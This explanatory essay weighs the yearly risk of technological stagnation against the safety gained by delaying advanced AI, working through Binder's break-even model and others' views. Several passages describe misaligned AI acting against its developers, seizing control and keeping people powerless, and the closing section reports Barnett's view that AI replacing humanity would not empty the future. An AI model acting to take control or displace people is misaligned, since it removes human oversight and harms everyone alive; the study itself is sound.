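# Comparing the annual cost of stagnation with the risk reduction bought by delaying AI

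## The choice between waiting and building advanced AI

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that can outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, including scientific research. Writers also call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), transformative AI or superintelligence. Many of them think introducing it will be dangerous, because people could lose control of such capable systems. Many also think it could later protect the world from wars, pandemics and other disasters. If developers wait to build it, they may learn more about how to make it safe, but in the meantime the world remains exposed to dangers that advanced AI might have removed.

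Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the choice to one facing a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up over time. Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but success would bring many healthy years. The patient might also wait for a more skilful surgeon. Bostrom prefers this analogy to the more common one of Russian roulette because a person can stay safe by declining to play Russian roulette, whereas he thinks there is no safe option with AI.

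The comparison fits an individual better than it fits humanity. Everyone alive today will die, and Bostrom's paper deals with their interests. Much of the dispute over timing is about whether civilisation as a whole has a comparable disease, and how fast that disease progresses.

Most of that dispute concerns existential catastrophe, which *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord gave two examples short of extinction: a collapse that ruins the environment and leaves people as foragers forever, and a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody can ever escape. Both qualify because they are permanent. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered.

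Stagnation is a long period in which technological and economic progress is slow or has stopped. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, it means that technology stays at its present level forever, while others use the word for the slower growth of recent decades. A stagnation that never ended might count as an existential catastrophe as Ord understands the term, since it would close off most of what humanity could have become, but a slow half-century would not.

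### State risk and transition risk

The two dangers in the surgery example are a state risk and a transition risk. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. A transition risk comes from passing from one condition to another, and people incur it once. According to the EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk*, Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, although a few earlier mentions exist. He discusses it in chapter 14, where he calls the second kind "step risk". The entry also points to chapter 7 of Ord's *The Precipice* (2020).

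A family living in a house with faulty wiring faces a state risk. Each night adds slightly to their cumulative chance of a fire, so they should call an electrician soon. A pedestrian who has to cross a busy road faces a transition risk. The danger comes from crossing, so waiting five more minutes on the pavement doesn't add to it, and may even reduce it if traffic thins out.

The standard civilisation-scale example of a state risk is an asteroid strike. If nobody can deflect asteroids, a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. AI is perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk, according to the EA Forum entry.

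The distinction matters because the two kinds of risk call for different timing. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (Sandberg, 2017) applies the survival curves that actuaries use for individuals to the human species, and concludes that people should reduce ongoing state risks as early as possible. Transition risks give no general reason to hurry or to wait. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if a dangerous experiment has a fixed chance of ending in disaster, moving it earlier or later doesn't change that chance. Waiting makes a transition safer only through what people learn or build in the meantime.

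Some dangers do not fit neatly into either state risk or transition risk. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, but the weapons still exist, and the cumulative chance of their use in a large war grows with every decade. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) therefore treats nuclear war as a human-made state risk. This weakens the EA Forum entry's argument that most existential risk lies in transitions because human-made risk is much larger than natural risk. That argument pairs natural risks with states and human-made risks with transitions.

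AI may be a mixture too. Bostrom concedes that it may arrive through gradual advances and deployments rather than a single launch, but he assumes a single launch to make the reasoning easier to follow. McAleese also assumes that a superintelligence with the right goals would be powerful enough to eliminate all further existential risk. Under that assumption, total risk jumps once and then stops rising. If some danger persisted after a successful transition, the benefit of that transition would be smaller.

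### Hazard rates, and why the units matter

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The rate is conditional because an existential catastrophe can happen only once, so the tenth year's risk applies only to a world that survived the first nine.

Suppose the hazard rate is the same every year and call it *h*. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − *h*, and the chance of surviving ten years is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself ten times, or (1 − *h*)¹⁰. To turn a risk per decade, *R*, into a risk per year, one runs this backwards:

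*h* = 1 − (1 − *R*)^(1/10)

A risk of 1% per decade is equivalent to 0.1005% per year, or about 0.1%. Dividing by ten gives nearly the same answer for small risks but is inaccurate for large ones, as the table shows.

| Risk per decade | Risk per year | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.10% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 1.05% | 65% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 99.9% |

Comparing the risk of stagnation per decade with the risk reduction from each year of delay can reverse a conclusion. If stagnation exposes the world to a 1% risk per decade, and each year of delay lowers the chance of a disastrous AI transition by 0.5 percentage points, then a year of waiting adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk from stagnation and removes five times as much from the transition. These figures favor delay, but someone who compared the 1% directly with the 0.5 points would choose haste.

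In a similar case, McAleese correctly converts risk per century to risk per year before comparing. He takes Ord's estimate of total natural risk, 1 in 10,000 per century, and divides it by a hundred to get 0.0001% per year. He then compares this with his own rough guess that a year of safety research lowers AI risk by about 1%, and concludes that natural hazards alone could not justify hurrying to build advanced AI.

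The chance that the AI transition ends in catastrophe, or failure probability, applies to an event that happens once, so only its change from one year to the next can be compared with a yearly hazard. People often mistake it for a yearly rate. They also often confuse percent with percentage points. If the failure probability falls from 20% to 19%, it has dropped by one percentage point but by 5 percent of its former value. McAleese's 1% is a percentage point, since he assumes that steady progress would take about 50 years to eliminate an initial risk of 50%.

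### What a year of delay means

If advanced AI is delayed by a year, other work continues. Doctors develop vaccines, diplomats negotiate over weapons, and AI researchers study how to control existing systems. Work also continues in synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, which McAleese says could produce existential risks of their own before advanced AI is available to help with them.

Each year of waiting adds a risk to survival called the stagnation hazard. This is the yearly chance of permanent catastrophe that successful advanced AI would remove. It excludes any danger that would be just as great after the transition, because hurrying would not help anyone escape that danger.

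Unlike a delay, a permanent ban avoids the transition risk altogether, but it leaves civilisation exposed to the background hazard indefinitely. If that hazard were 1% per decade, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting about 690 years, and over a long enough time its survival would become very unlikely unless something else reduced the hazard. A one-year delay at the same hazard adds one-tenth of a percentage point of risk.

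Public proposals do not always distinguish between the two. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, call for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom observes that their proposed treaty has no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to postpone superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, and they do not think anyone can prevent it for good. If superintelligence would otherwise have come in 2030, their plan would delay it by ten years, and at a hazard of 1% per decade the added exposure would be about 1%.

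Delaying AI for a year is also different from stopping all research for a year. If all research stopped, the world would still face the background hazard but learn nothing that made the AI transition safer. An actual delay would probably fall between the two, since a rule that kept scientists from using existing AI tools would slow medicine and safety research along with everything else. This distinction affects how well economic arguments about growth apply to AI, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main results concern an acceleration of all technology at once. They acknowledge that governments can often speed up or hold back individual technologies, and write that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more against pandemics than changing the pace of all research.

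### The case for haste

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and invested early in Facebook and OpenAI, is the best-known proponent of the view that stagnation is the great danger. According to The Harvard Salient, which interviewed him, he first argued publicly in 2011 that technological growth has slowed since the 1970s and that economic stagnation has followed. He traces many present social and economic problems to this slowdown. Someone who accepts this diagnosis has a reason to want advanced AI, which could do research itself and might speed up progress in the other sciences.

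Thiel's thesis, however, is about prosperity and social health, and a society can be poor and discontented for a long time without dying out. Linking stagnation to extinction risk requires a second claim, that a society which stops advancing remains in danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make this claim. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs, dirty industrialisation and biological hazards again. "With enough replays of the past century, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable," they write. On this view, lasting safety is possible only at a more advanced stage of development, and the sooner the world gets there, the less time it spends at risk. They conclude that concern for long-term survival "should typically motivate speeding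 rather than slowing technological development."

The argument is strong against permanent stagnation, because any constant hazard, however small, is eventually fatal. It is much weaker against a delay of one year, or even ten, because disaster is inevitable only if the risk recurs indefinitely.

### The case for delay

Those who favour delay worry about the transition to superintelligence. Nobody has experience with superintelligent systems, and a first attempt that goes wrong may leave no chance of a second. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the 2040 plan, told Axios that delay "gives society more time to prepare" and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings. His co-author Thomas Larsen wants development to be slower as well as later, taking perhaps a decade instead of a single year. In *The Precipice*, Ord makes a broader argument that humanity's power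 has grown enormously while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly". But he does not suggest backing away from the danger forever. He told Fitch that he pictures a narrow ledge that humanity has to walk along, with a drop on one side.

The case for delay also depends on how the state risks of the world before AI compare with the step risk from AI itself. Bostrom took the state risks to be low by comparison in *Superintelligence*, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the book. The notes also contain an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars and have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so there must be at least one step between a bare star and a spacefaring society that almost nobody gets past. If that step lies in humanity's future, something is likely to stop us too. It is probably not an AI that seizes control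 and expands through space, because such an AI would be as visible as a spacefaring civilisation. That leaves dangers that strike before advanced AI arrives, which would then be worse than Bostrom supposed.

The objection is incomplete, because the hard step may be behind us, for example in the origin of life, and an AI could destroy its makers without going on to colonise anything. Even someone who finds the objection persuasive can't derive a hazard rate from it. A barrier ahead of us might come within the next decade or at any time in the next ten thousand years, and the risk from a year's delay would be very different in the two cases.

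## When one more year of waiting lowers total risk

How long to wait depends on both the stagnation hazard and how much safer the AI transition becomes during the delay. In 2021, Damon Binder published a short model that compares the two. Binder assumes that people want only to reach a world where advanced AI has arrived safely, and asks which launch date gives them the best chance.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies move computing power from making models more capable to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that doing this from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a one-year delay is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

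### Surviving the wait and surviving the launch

For things to go well, civilisation has to last until the launch, and the launch has to succeed. If civilisation has a 95% chance of lasting that long and the launch then has a 90% chance of succeeding, the chance of both is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%.

If the stagnation hazard is present at every moment and stays constant at *s* per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*st*), where e is about 2.718. For small hazards, multiplying yearly survival chances together gives almost the same result. At 0.1% a year, both methods give a 95.5% chance of surviving 46 years.

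Call the failure probability *p*(*t*), since it depends on the launch date. The chance that a launch at time *t* succeeds is 1 − *p*(*t*), so the chance of reaching a good outcome is:

*V*(*t*) = e^(−*st*) × (1 − *p*(*t*))

Waiting makes the first factor smaller. If people use the time well, it makes the second factor larger.

### The break-even rule

If 100,000 copies of our world, each with a stagnation hazard of 0.1% a year and a failure probability of 20%, all launch AI today, 80,000 reach a good outcome. If they all wait a year, background catastrophes destroy 100 of them before the launch. But 20 of those 100 would have failed at the launch anyway, so waiting loses only 80 good outcomes. To make up for that, the year has to lower the failure probability by about 80 in 100,000, or 0.08 percentage points.

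In general, a year of waiting costs *s* × (1 − *p*), which is the chance of a background catastrophe multiplied by the chance that the launch would have gone well. This is the break-even reduction. Waiting pays when:

yearly fall in *p* > *s*(1 − *p*)

Calculus gives the same answer. Writing *p*′ for the rate at which *p* changes, which is negative while the transition is getting safer, the slope of *V* is:

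*V*′(*t*) = e^(−*st*) × [−*p*′(*t*) − *s*(1 − *p*(*t*))]

The factor outside the brackets is always positive, so further waiting keeps raising the chance of a good outcome as long as *p* falls by more than *s*(1 − *p*).

The rule only compares dates that are close together, a limit Binder acknowledges. If safety research went slowly for five years and then had a breakthrough, one year of waiting could lower the chance of a good outcome while ten years raised it. So someone who finds that waiting one more year wouldn't lower total risk still has to check whether a longer wait would.

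There is also a limit to how long a wait can be worthwhile, however fast safety improves. In the example above, launching today has an 80% chance of success. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, civilisation has only an 80% chance of still existing after 223 years, so even a perfectly safe launch then would be no better than launching today. At 1% a year, that point comes after 22 years. Binder concludes more generally that if the background hazard never falls below some fixed level, people should eventually launch no matter how dangerous the system is, because the alternative is certain extinction.

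### The risk at which to stop waiting

To find the best date, one has to say how the failure probability falls over time. Binder assumes that it falls by a constant proportion each year:

*p*(*t*) = *p*₀e^(−*λt*)

Here *p*₀ is the failure probability today and *λ* is the rate of safety progress. At a rate of 5%, a year of waiting lowers a 20% risk to about 19% and a 2% risk to about 1.9%. Each year removes less risk than the one before, though real safety research might not follow this pattern.

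The yearly fall in risk is now *λp*. Waiting should stop when this equals its cost:

*λp* = *s*(1 − *p*)

Moving the terms containing *p* to one side gives *p*(*s* + *λ*) = *s*, so the threshold risk is:

*p*\* = *s* / (*s* + *λ*)

People should wait until the risk falls to this level, then launch. Today's risk, *p*₀, does not appear in the formula. It affects how long people have to wait to reach the threshold, but people in two worlds with the same hazard and rate of progress should accept the same final risk, even if one world starts at 20% and the other at 80%.

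In Binder's example, background risk is 0.1% a year and the failure probability falls by 10% a year, so the threshold is 0.1 / 10.1, or about 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily a gamble with a few per cent chance of failure could be rational for humanity.

The best delay is the time it takes *p* to fall from its starting value to the threshold:

*t*\* = (1/*λ*) × ln(*p*₀/*p*\*)

Bostrom derives a more general formula for the lifespans of people alive today, which reduces to this one if successful AI removes all further risk of death. If some yearly risk remained after a successful transition (a residual hazard), people would lose less by waiting.

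### The same choice at two hazard rates

Suppose the stagnation hazard is 0.1% a year, the probability of failure is 20%, and safety progress cuts that probability by 5% a year. One more year of waiting then lowers total risk if it reduces the failure probability by more than 0.1% × 0.8, or 0.08 percentage points. The first year of waiting reduces it by about 1 point, which is about 12 times the reduction needed to break even.

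The threshold is 0.1 / 5.1, or about 2%. The failure probability takes about 46 years to fall to that level. Over that time, something else has a 4.5% chance of wiping out civilisation. The launch then carries a 2% risk, so the chance of a good outcome is 0.955 × 0.98, or about 94%, compared with 80% for launching immediately.

If the stagnation hazard is instead 1% a year and everything else stays the same, the break-even reduction rises to 0.8 points, so the first year of waiting lowers total risk only slightly. The threshold is 1 / 6, or about 17%, and the failure probability reaches it in under four years. Waiting until then raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 80.3%.

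| Years of waiting | Failure probability at launch | Good outcome, hazard 0.1% a year | Good outcome, hazard 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 4 | 16.4% | 83.3% | 80.3% |
| 10 | 12.1% | 87.0% | 79.5% |
| 20 | 7.4% | 90.8% | 75.8% |
| 46 | 2.0% | 93.6% | 61.9% |
| 60 | 1.0% | 93.2% | 54.3% |

At the lower hazard, the exact launch date matters little once people have waited a few decades. The first ten years of waiting provide about half of the total gain, and launching after 30 years is less than one point worse than launching on the best date. At the higher hazard, waiting longer than about seven and a half years is worse than launching immediately. If the hazard were above 1.25% a year, even the first year of waiting would not lower total risk.

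A mistake about the hazard could therefore be serious. If people believed it was 0.1% when it was really 1%, and waited the full 46 years, their chance of a good outcome would fall from 80% to 62%. The opposite mistake, launching after four years when the hazard was really 0.1%, would lower their chance by about 10 points. People could correct either mistake by revising their estimates while they wait, but they could not reverse a launch.

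The 46-year figure also depends on safety improving by 5% a year for almost half a century while the background hazard stays the same. Either forecast would be hard to defend over that long. Deciding whether to wait one more year requires only today's failure probability, the present hazard and an estimate of how much safer the transition will be in twelve months.

### McAleese's comparison

In an early estimate from 2022, McAleese guessed that each year of delay would reduce AI risk by one percentage point. He compared this with the risk from natural and other human-made dangers, using figures from Ord's *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of existential catastrophe over a century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. With natural hazards included, the total is about 0.003% a year. A year of delay would therefore remove about 300 times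 as much risk as it added. McAleese concluded that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

McAleese is more worried about new technologies. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers add up to about 8% over the century, which McAleese notes is close to Ord's 10% for AI. He thinks the strongest argument for hurrying is that advanced AI could help with these dangers. Spread evenly over a century, however, 8% is about 0.08% a year, far less than the one percentage point that he thinks a year of delay removes. The argument for hurrying would be stronger if much of that danger fell within the next few years.

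McAleese's rule is to delay if a year of safety research removes more risk than the year adds from other sources, and to hurry if it removes less. He compares the fall in failure probability with the added risk, *s*, but he should compare it with *s*(1 − *p*). His starting risk, *p*, is 50%, so waiting adds half the risk he calculated, and the ratio of risk removed to risk added is above 600 instead of 300. His conclusion stays the same.

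The omission matters when the failure probability is high and the two sides of the comparison are close. Suppose that *p* is 90%, the stagnation hazard is 1% a year, and a year of research would lower *p* by half a point. Under McAleese's rule, people should launch now, because half a point is less than the one-point hazard. But launching now gives a 10% chance of success, and waiting a year gives 0.99 × 10.5%, or about 10.4%. Waiting is better because the break-even reduction is only 0.1 points. The omission can only bias the rule towards haste, so when the rule favours delay, delay is correct. At a failure probability of 10% or less, the omitted factor changes the break-even reduction by a tenth at most, which is trivial compared with the uncertainty in the other numbers.

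McAleese's estimate of one percentage point a year is far more open to question. In a scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a 12-month pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, a reduction 35 times as large. Gan took both percentages from judgments by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements, and worked out how productive safety research would have to be to produce them. The scenario also concerns a pause just after AI has fully automated software engineering, whereas McAleese was estimating the effect of an average year of research from 2022 onwards. Even so, a disagreement this large about the benefit of a year matters more than the missing factor.

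Gan states the break-even condition in terms of the value of a month, which is the danger a month of research removes minus the danger of standing still. The research removes some fraction of all the danger still ahead. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazard rates over time. A cumulative hazard *H* corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75% risk is a cumulative hazard of 1.386. At the start of his scenario, a month of research lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.119, and waiting adds about 0.002. With this measure, the factor (1 − *p*) disappears, and one can compare the amount removed directly with the amount added, as McAleese tried to do with probabilities.

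### What the model assumes

In Binder's model, the world faces only background hazards until a single launch date, when it faces the whole risk from AI. Bostrom expects the main considerations to carry over to a more gradual process. Gan's model is gradual, and it still compares the safety gained by waiting with the danger added, but that danger comes from AI systems already in use. The longer a powerful model operates, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. In his scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. If safety research keeps its usual share of computing power, a pause stops lowering total risk about 16 months in, because the model then in use is already dangerous and little of the remaining risk can still be avoided. A pause at that stage could do harm even if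 nuclear war and pandemics posed no threat.

Binder also assumes that an attempt to build advanced AI always produces it. But if a failed attempt would leave people roughly where they were, the possibility of failure does not change whether trying is better than waiting.

The model treats every successful transition as equally good and every catastrophe as total, and it gives no weight to anything that happens before the launch. It therefore leaves out disasters that would kill half of humanity, as well as deaths from ordinary diseases during a 46-year wait.

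Finally, the calculation assumes that one decision-maker chooses the date for everyone. In reality, as Bostrom writes, no one has full control over timing, and the best date may be out of reach. Under competition, even a well-understood danger can fail to deter deployment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would harm every competitor, regardless of who caused it. Each competitor therefore counts the same risk whether it deploys earlier or later, so the risk cancels out of the decision and does not slow the race, however large the catastrophe.

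*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* reaches a similar result for firms that have to divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. The break-even rule can still identify a date that would be better for all the firms, but none can bring it about alone.

### Actors who fear for their own survival

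Even an actor with complete control might choose a date that is bad for humanity. Binder points out that most actors care more about the survival of themselves, their ideals or their descendants than about the survival of the species. A war that destroyed one country could leave humanity intact, so the hazard its government cares about is higher than the hazard to humanity. A higher *s* raises the threshold and leads to an earlier launch.

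Suppose a government thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war, while the annual hazard to humanity is 0.1%. Safety improves by 10% a year, as in Binder's example, and the failure probability starts at 20%. The government's threshold is 1 / 11, or about 9%, so it would launch after about 8 years. For humanity, the threshold is 1% and the best delay is about 30 years. Launching at the government's preferred time would lower humanity's chance of a good outcome from about 96% to 90%.

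Binder suggests that publishing a new safety technique could therefore increase existential risk, by bringing the failure probability below a selfish actor's threshold while it is still above humanity's. But publishing does harm only if something, such as a treaty or the loss of its technical lead, would otherwise have held the government in this example back until the risk was much lower. If the government would have launched anyway once the risk fell to 9%, a technique that took the risk straight to 8% would make its launch earlier and slightly safer.

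The danger is greater when developers can choose how powerful a system to deploy, as well as when to deploy it. *Notes on risk compensation* examines a lab that makes this choice after other people have done the safety research. If the research is poor and the lab would rather have no AI than risk extinction, it deploys nothing and the risk is zero. Better research can make a powerful system worth deploying despite the remaining danger, so the risk rises. Similarly, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Later improvements did make each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly. Safety research would reduce AI risk in the same way once labs had little left to gain from deploying more powerful systems.

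## Why escape from stagnation counts only if the AI transition succeeds

Escaping stagnation has no value if the launch of advanced AI goes wrong, just as a heart patient who dies on the operating table gains nothing from having escaped the disease. The break-even reduction, *s*(1 − *p*), therefore includes the factor (1 − *p*), the probability that the launch goes well.

At a stagnation hazard of 1% a year, waiting a year destroys 100 of every 10,000 worlds. If the AI transition has a 10% chance of failing, 90 of those 100 would have reached a good outcome by launching now, compared with only 40 if the chance of failure is 60%.

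McAleese's rule is in effect a shortcut that credits AI with saving all 100 worlds and then subtracts the extra risk of launching early. Suppose another year of safety research would lower the failure probability by 0.6 percentage points. Under the shortcut, launching now gains 1 point and loses 0.6, so it beats waiting by 0.4 points however dangerous AI is. The table compares this with the correct calculation.

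| Failure probability today | Good outcome, launching now | Good outcome, launching in a year | True gain from launching now | Gain by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.0% | 89.7% | +0.3 points | +0.4 points |
| 60% | 40.0% | 40.2% | −0.2 points | +0.4 points |

When the probability of failure is 10%, the shortcut is slightly off, but at 60% it recommends launching when waiting is better. It subtracts only the 0.6 points of extra risk from launching a year early. The probability of failure after waiting a year would be 59.4%, so most of the worlds that the shortcut counts as saved would be lost to AI failure.

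Simple subtraction works for choosing between launching now and never launching, but using it to choose between two launch dates is a mistake. If background hazards would destroy 30% of worlds over the period in question, a launch with a 10% failure probability raises survival from 70% to 90%, a gain of 30 − 10 = 20 points. No discount applies, because worlds that never launch never face the risk from AI.

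### When success leaves some danger behind

The basic rule assumes that a successful transition ends all danger. If a hazard of *s*₁ a year remains afterward, AI offers less of an escape, and *s* must be the whole yearly hazard before the transition, including the part that AI would not remove.

Suppose that people value each year civilisation survives equally. With a constant hazard of *s*₁, civilisation lasts 1/*s*₁ years on average after a successful transition, so a residual hazard of 0.05% means an expected 2,000 years. Waiting a year puts that future at risk, at an expected cost of *s*(1 − *p*)/*s*₁ years. In return, any fall in the failure probability adds (fall in *p*)/*s*₁ years, and civilisation also gets to live through the year of waiting itself. The two sides balance when:

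(fall in *p*)/*s*₁ + 1 = *s*(1 − *p*)/*s*₁

Multiplying by *s*₁ gives a break-even reduction of *s*(1 − *p*) − *s*₁. If safety progress lowers *p* by *λp* a year, the threshold risk is:

*p*\* = (*s* − *s*₁) / (*s* + *λ*)

The same formula follows from Appendix A of Bostrom's paper, where the hazards are an individual's yearly chances of death before and after AI. He assumes that a successful transition would cut this chance 35-fold, so the remaining hazard hardly affects his threshold. Nobody can assume so large a cut in the risk to civilisation.

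If the hazard before the transition is 0.1% a year and the rate of safety progress is 5%, an AI that removes all danger is worth launching once its failure probability falls to about 2%. For an AI that only halves the hazard, the threshold is 0.05 / 5.1, or about 1%. If the failure probability starts at 20%, it takes about 60 years to fall to this lower threshold, compared with 46 years to reach 2%. If success left the hazard unchanged, the threshold would be zero, because launching would add risk without making civilisation last any longer.

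They might still take it to live better lives. In Appendix C, Bostrom gives years after the transition a different quality from years before it. Without time discounting, his formula amounts to dividing *s*₁ by the number of present years that one later year is worth. If later years were twice as good, the threshold for the AI that halves the hazard would rise from 1% to about 1.5%. No improvement in quality could raise it above 2%, because people have to survive the wait and the launch to benefit from the improvement.

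### Whether safety would last

An AI could do what its makers intended and still leave the world in danger. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* describes several ways this could happen. AI might make people richer without making them safer, or it might advance other dangerous technologies, such as bioengineering, faster than anyone could learn to manage them. In the second case, *s*₁ could exceed *s*.

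In *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts more generally that humanity will reach lasting safety. He argues against the view that reducing existential risk matters far more than anything else. He thinks this view depends on humanity living through a "time of perils", a short period of high risk followed by a very long period of low risk. Harris, summarising the paper, describes the assumption as fewer than 50 centuries of elevated risk, followed by risk below 1% per century.

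The case for hurrying AI can still hold if the residual risk is somewhat higher than that. If success lowered the annual hazard from 0.1% to 0.01%, or about 1% per century, the threshold would be about 1.8%, close to the 2% for complete safety. Timing depends on how far the hazard falls relative to its present level.

Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting safety are weak. Several writers have suggested that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, but none has made the argument precise. The argument that richer societies will spend more on safety assumes that consumption is the source of danger, when technology plausibly drives the worst risks. He also thinks that settling other planets would give little protection against bioterrorism or misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with its makers' goals).

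*Space settlement and the time of perils* disputes the last point, arguing that humans, like other species, are more likely to survive if they are widely spread. Commenting on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum version of Thorstad's argument, one reader added that a pandemic would have trouble reaching Mars unnoticed and spreading between airlocked habitats. Thorstad replied that someone could activate a sleeper virus only after it had infected everyone, and that travellers might already have carried it to Mars by then, though he doesn't think such an attack is very likely. The exchange suggests that distance protects people much better from accidents than from someone trying to kill them all.

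Thorstad set aside the possibility that AI itself would bring lasting safety. Some readers of Harris's summary objected that this possibility is the main reason people believe in a time of perils. It is also the possibility that matters most for the timing of AI. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggested that AI with the right goals could block AI with the wrong ones, cheap detection and sterilisation could stop pandemics, and AI police systems could enforce bans on wars of mass destruction for billions of years. These mechanisms are plausible, but so are the ways safety could fail that Rethink Priorities describes.

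The same commenter argued that people do not need to be confident that safety would last. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that when the right discount rate is uncertain, the lowest plausible rate dominates over long periods, and hazards work the same way. Suppose a successful transition is equally likely to leave the hazard at 0.1% a year or lower it to 0.001%. Civilisation would last 1,000 years on average in the first case and 100,000 in the second, so its expected lifetime would be 50,500 years, the same as under a constant hazard of about 0.002% a year. The threshold is therefore 1.9%, almost as high as if safety were certain.

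This reply depends on giving distant years the same weight as near ones. If people discounted the future by 1% a year, the same even chance would be equivalent to a residual hazard of about 0.048%, nearly the simple average of the two. Thorstad's doubts therefore matter much more to someone concerned with the next few centuries than to someone who weights every future year equally.

Another commenter argued that long survival is evidence of low risk. A civilisation that has lasted 79 centuries probably did not face a 10% risk in each one, just as a basketball team that wins most of its games was probably better than forecasters thought. The point is sound, but it applies equally to a civilisation that lasts that long without advanced AI, so it does not show that AI would lower the risk.

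### When a catastrophe is not total

The basic rule also assumes that a background catastrophe and a failed AI transition would each destroy everything of value. Suppose instead that a background catastrophe leaves a share *z* of the value of a successful future, and a failed transition leaves a share *f*. Launching now is then worth 1 − *p*(1 − *f*).

A background catastrophe during a year of waiting would replace that with *z*, so the year has an expected cost of *s*[1 − *p*(1 − *f*) − *z*]. Each point by which the failure probability falls is worth 1 − *f* points of value. Dividing the cost by 1 − *f* gives the break-even reduction:

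*s*[(1 − *z*)/(1 − *f*) − *p*]

With a constant rate of safety progress, the threshold is the basic one, *s*/(*s* + *λ*), multiplied by (1 − *z*)/(1 − *f*). The table applies this formula to a world with a 0.1% annual hazard, a 20% failure probability and 5% safety progress.

| What a catastrophe leaves | Break-even reduction | Threshold risk | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in either case | 0.08 points | 2.0% | 46 years |
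| Half after a background catastrophe (*z* = 0.5) | 0.03 points | 1.0% | 60 years |
| Half after a failed transition (*f* = 0.5) | 0.18 points | 3.9% | 33 years |

If both shares are one half, they cancel out and the threshold returns to 2%. Someone who points out that humanity might recover from a nuclear war therefore also has to ask whether it might recover from a failed transition before drawing any conclusion about timing.

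Thorstad recalls Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Civilisation could, and probably would, be rebuilt after the smaller war, he writes. But its survivors would still have to go through an AI transition of their own. If that transition were as dangerous as ours, and the chance of rebuilding were *R*, then *z* would be *R*(1 − *p*). With nothing left after a failed transition, the break-even reduction becomes:

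*s*(1 − *p*)(1 − *R*)

A catastrophe counts only if civilisation never recovers from it. If recovery is certain, a war would delay the AI transition and kill enormous numbers of people, but avoiding it would not improve the odds for the long-run future.

One commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* noted that a 90% to 99% chance of recovery from collapse would make the expected long-run loss 1% to 10% of the loss from extinction. The commenter suspected that people overrate the chance of recovery, and pointed out that collapse may be much more likely than extinction. A 1% yearly chance of collapse, with a 90% chance of recovery, adds as much to the expected loss from waiting as a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction.

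### What a failed transition would leave

Bostrom considers it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. He suggests that the failure probability could be read more generally as the expected share of the population that dies. This works for counting deaths among people alive now, but it can be misleading about the long-run future. A launch that is certain to kill half of humanity has the same expected death toll as one with a 50% chance of killing everyone, but only the second could leave nobody to rebuild.

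Survival alone does not make *f* large, either. An AI might take control without killing anyone but keep people permanently powerless, as would the inescapable totalitarian regime that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. If the AI treated them well, some would say much of the future's value remained, while others would say humanity had lost what mattered most.

Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues for a much higher *f*. A large asteroid could end intelligent life on Earth, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive. They could build a civilisation and eventually spread through space. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". He writes that it would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but that the long-run future would not be empty.

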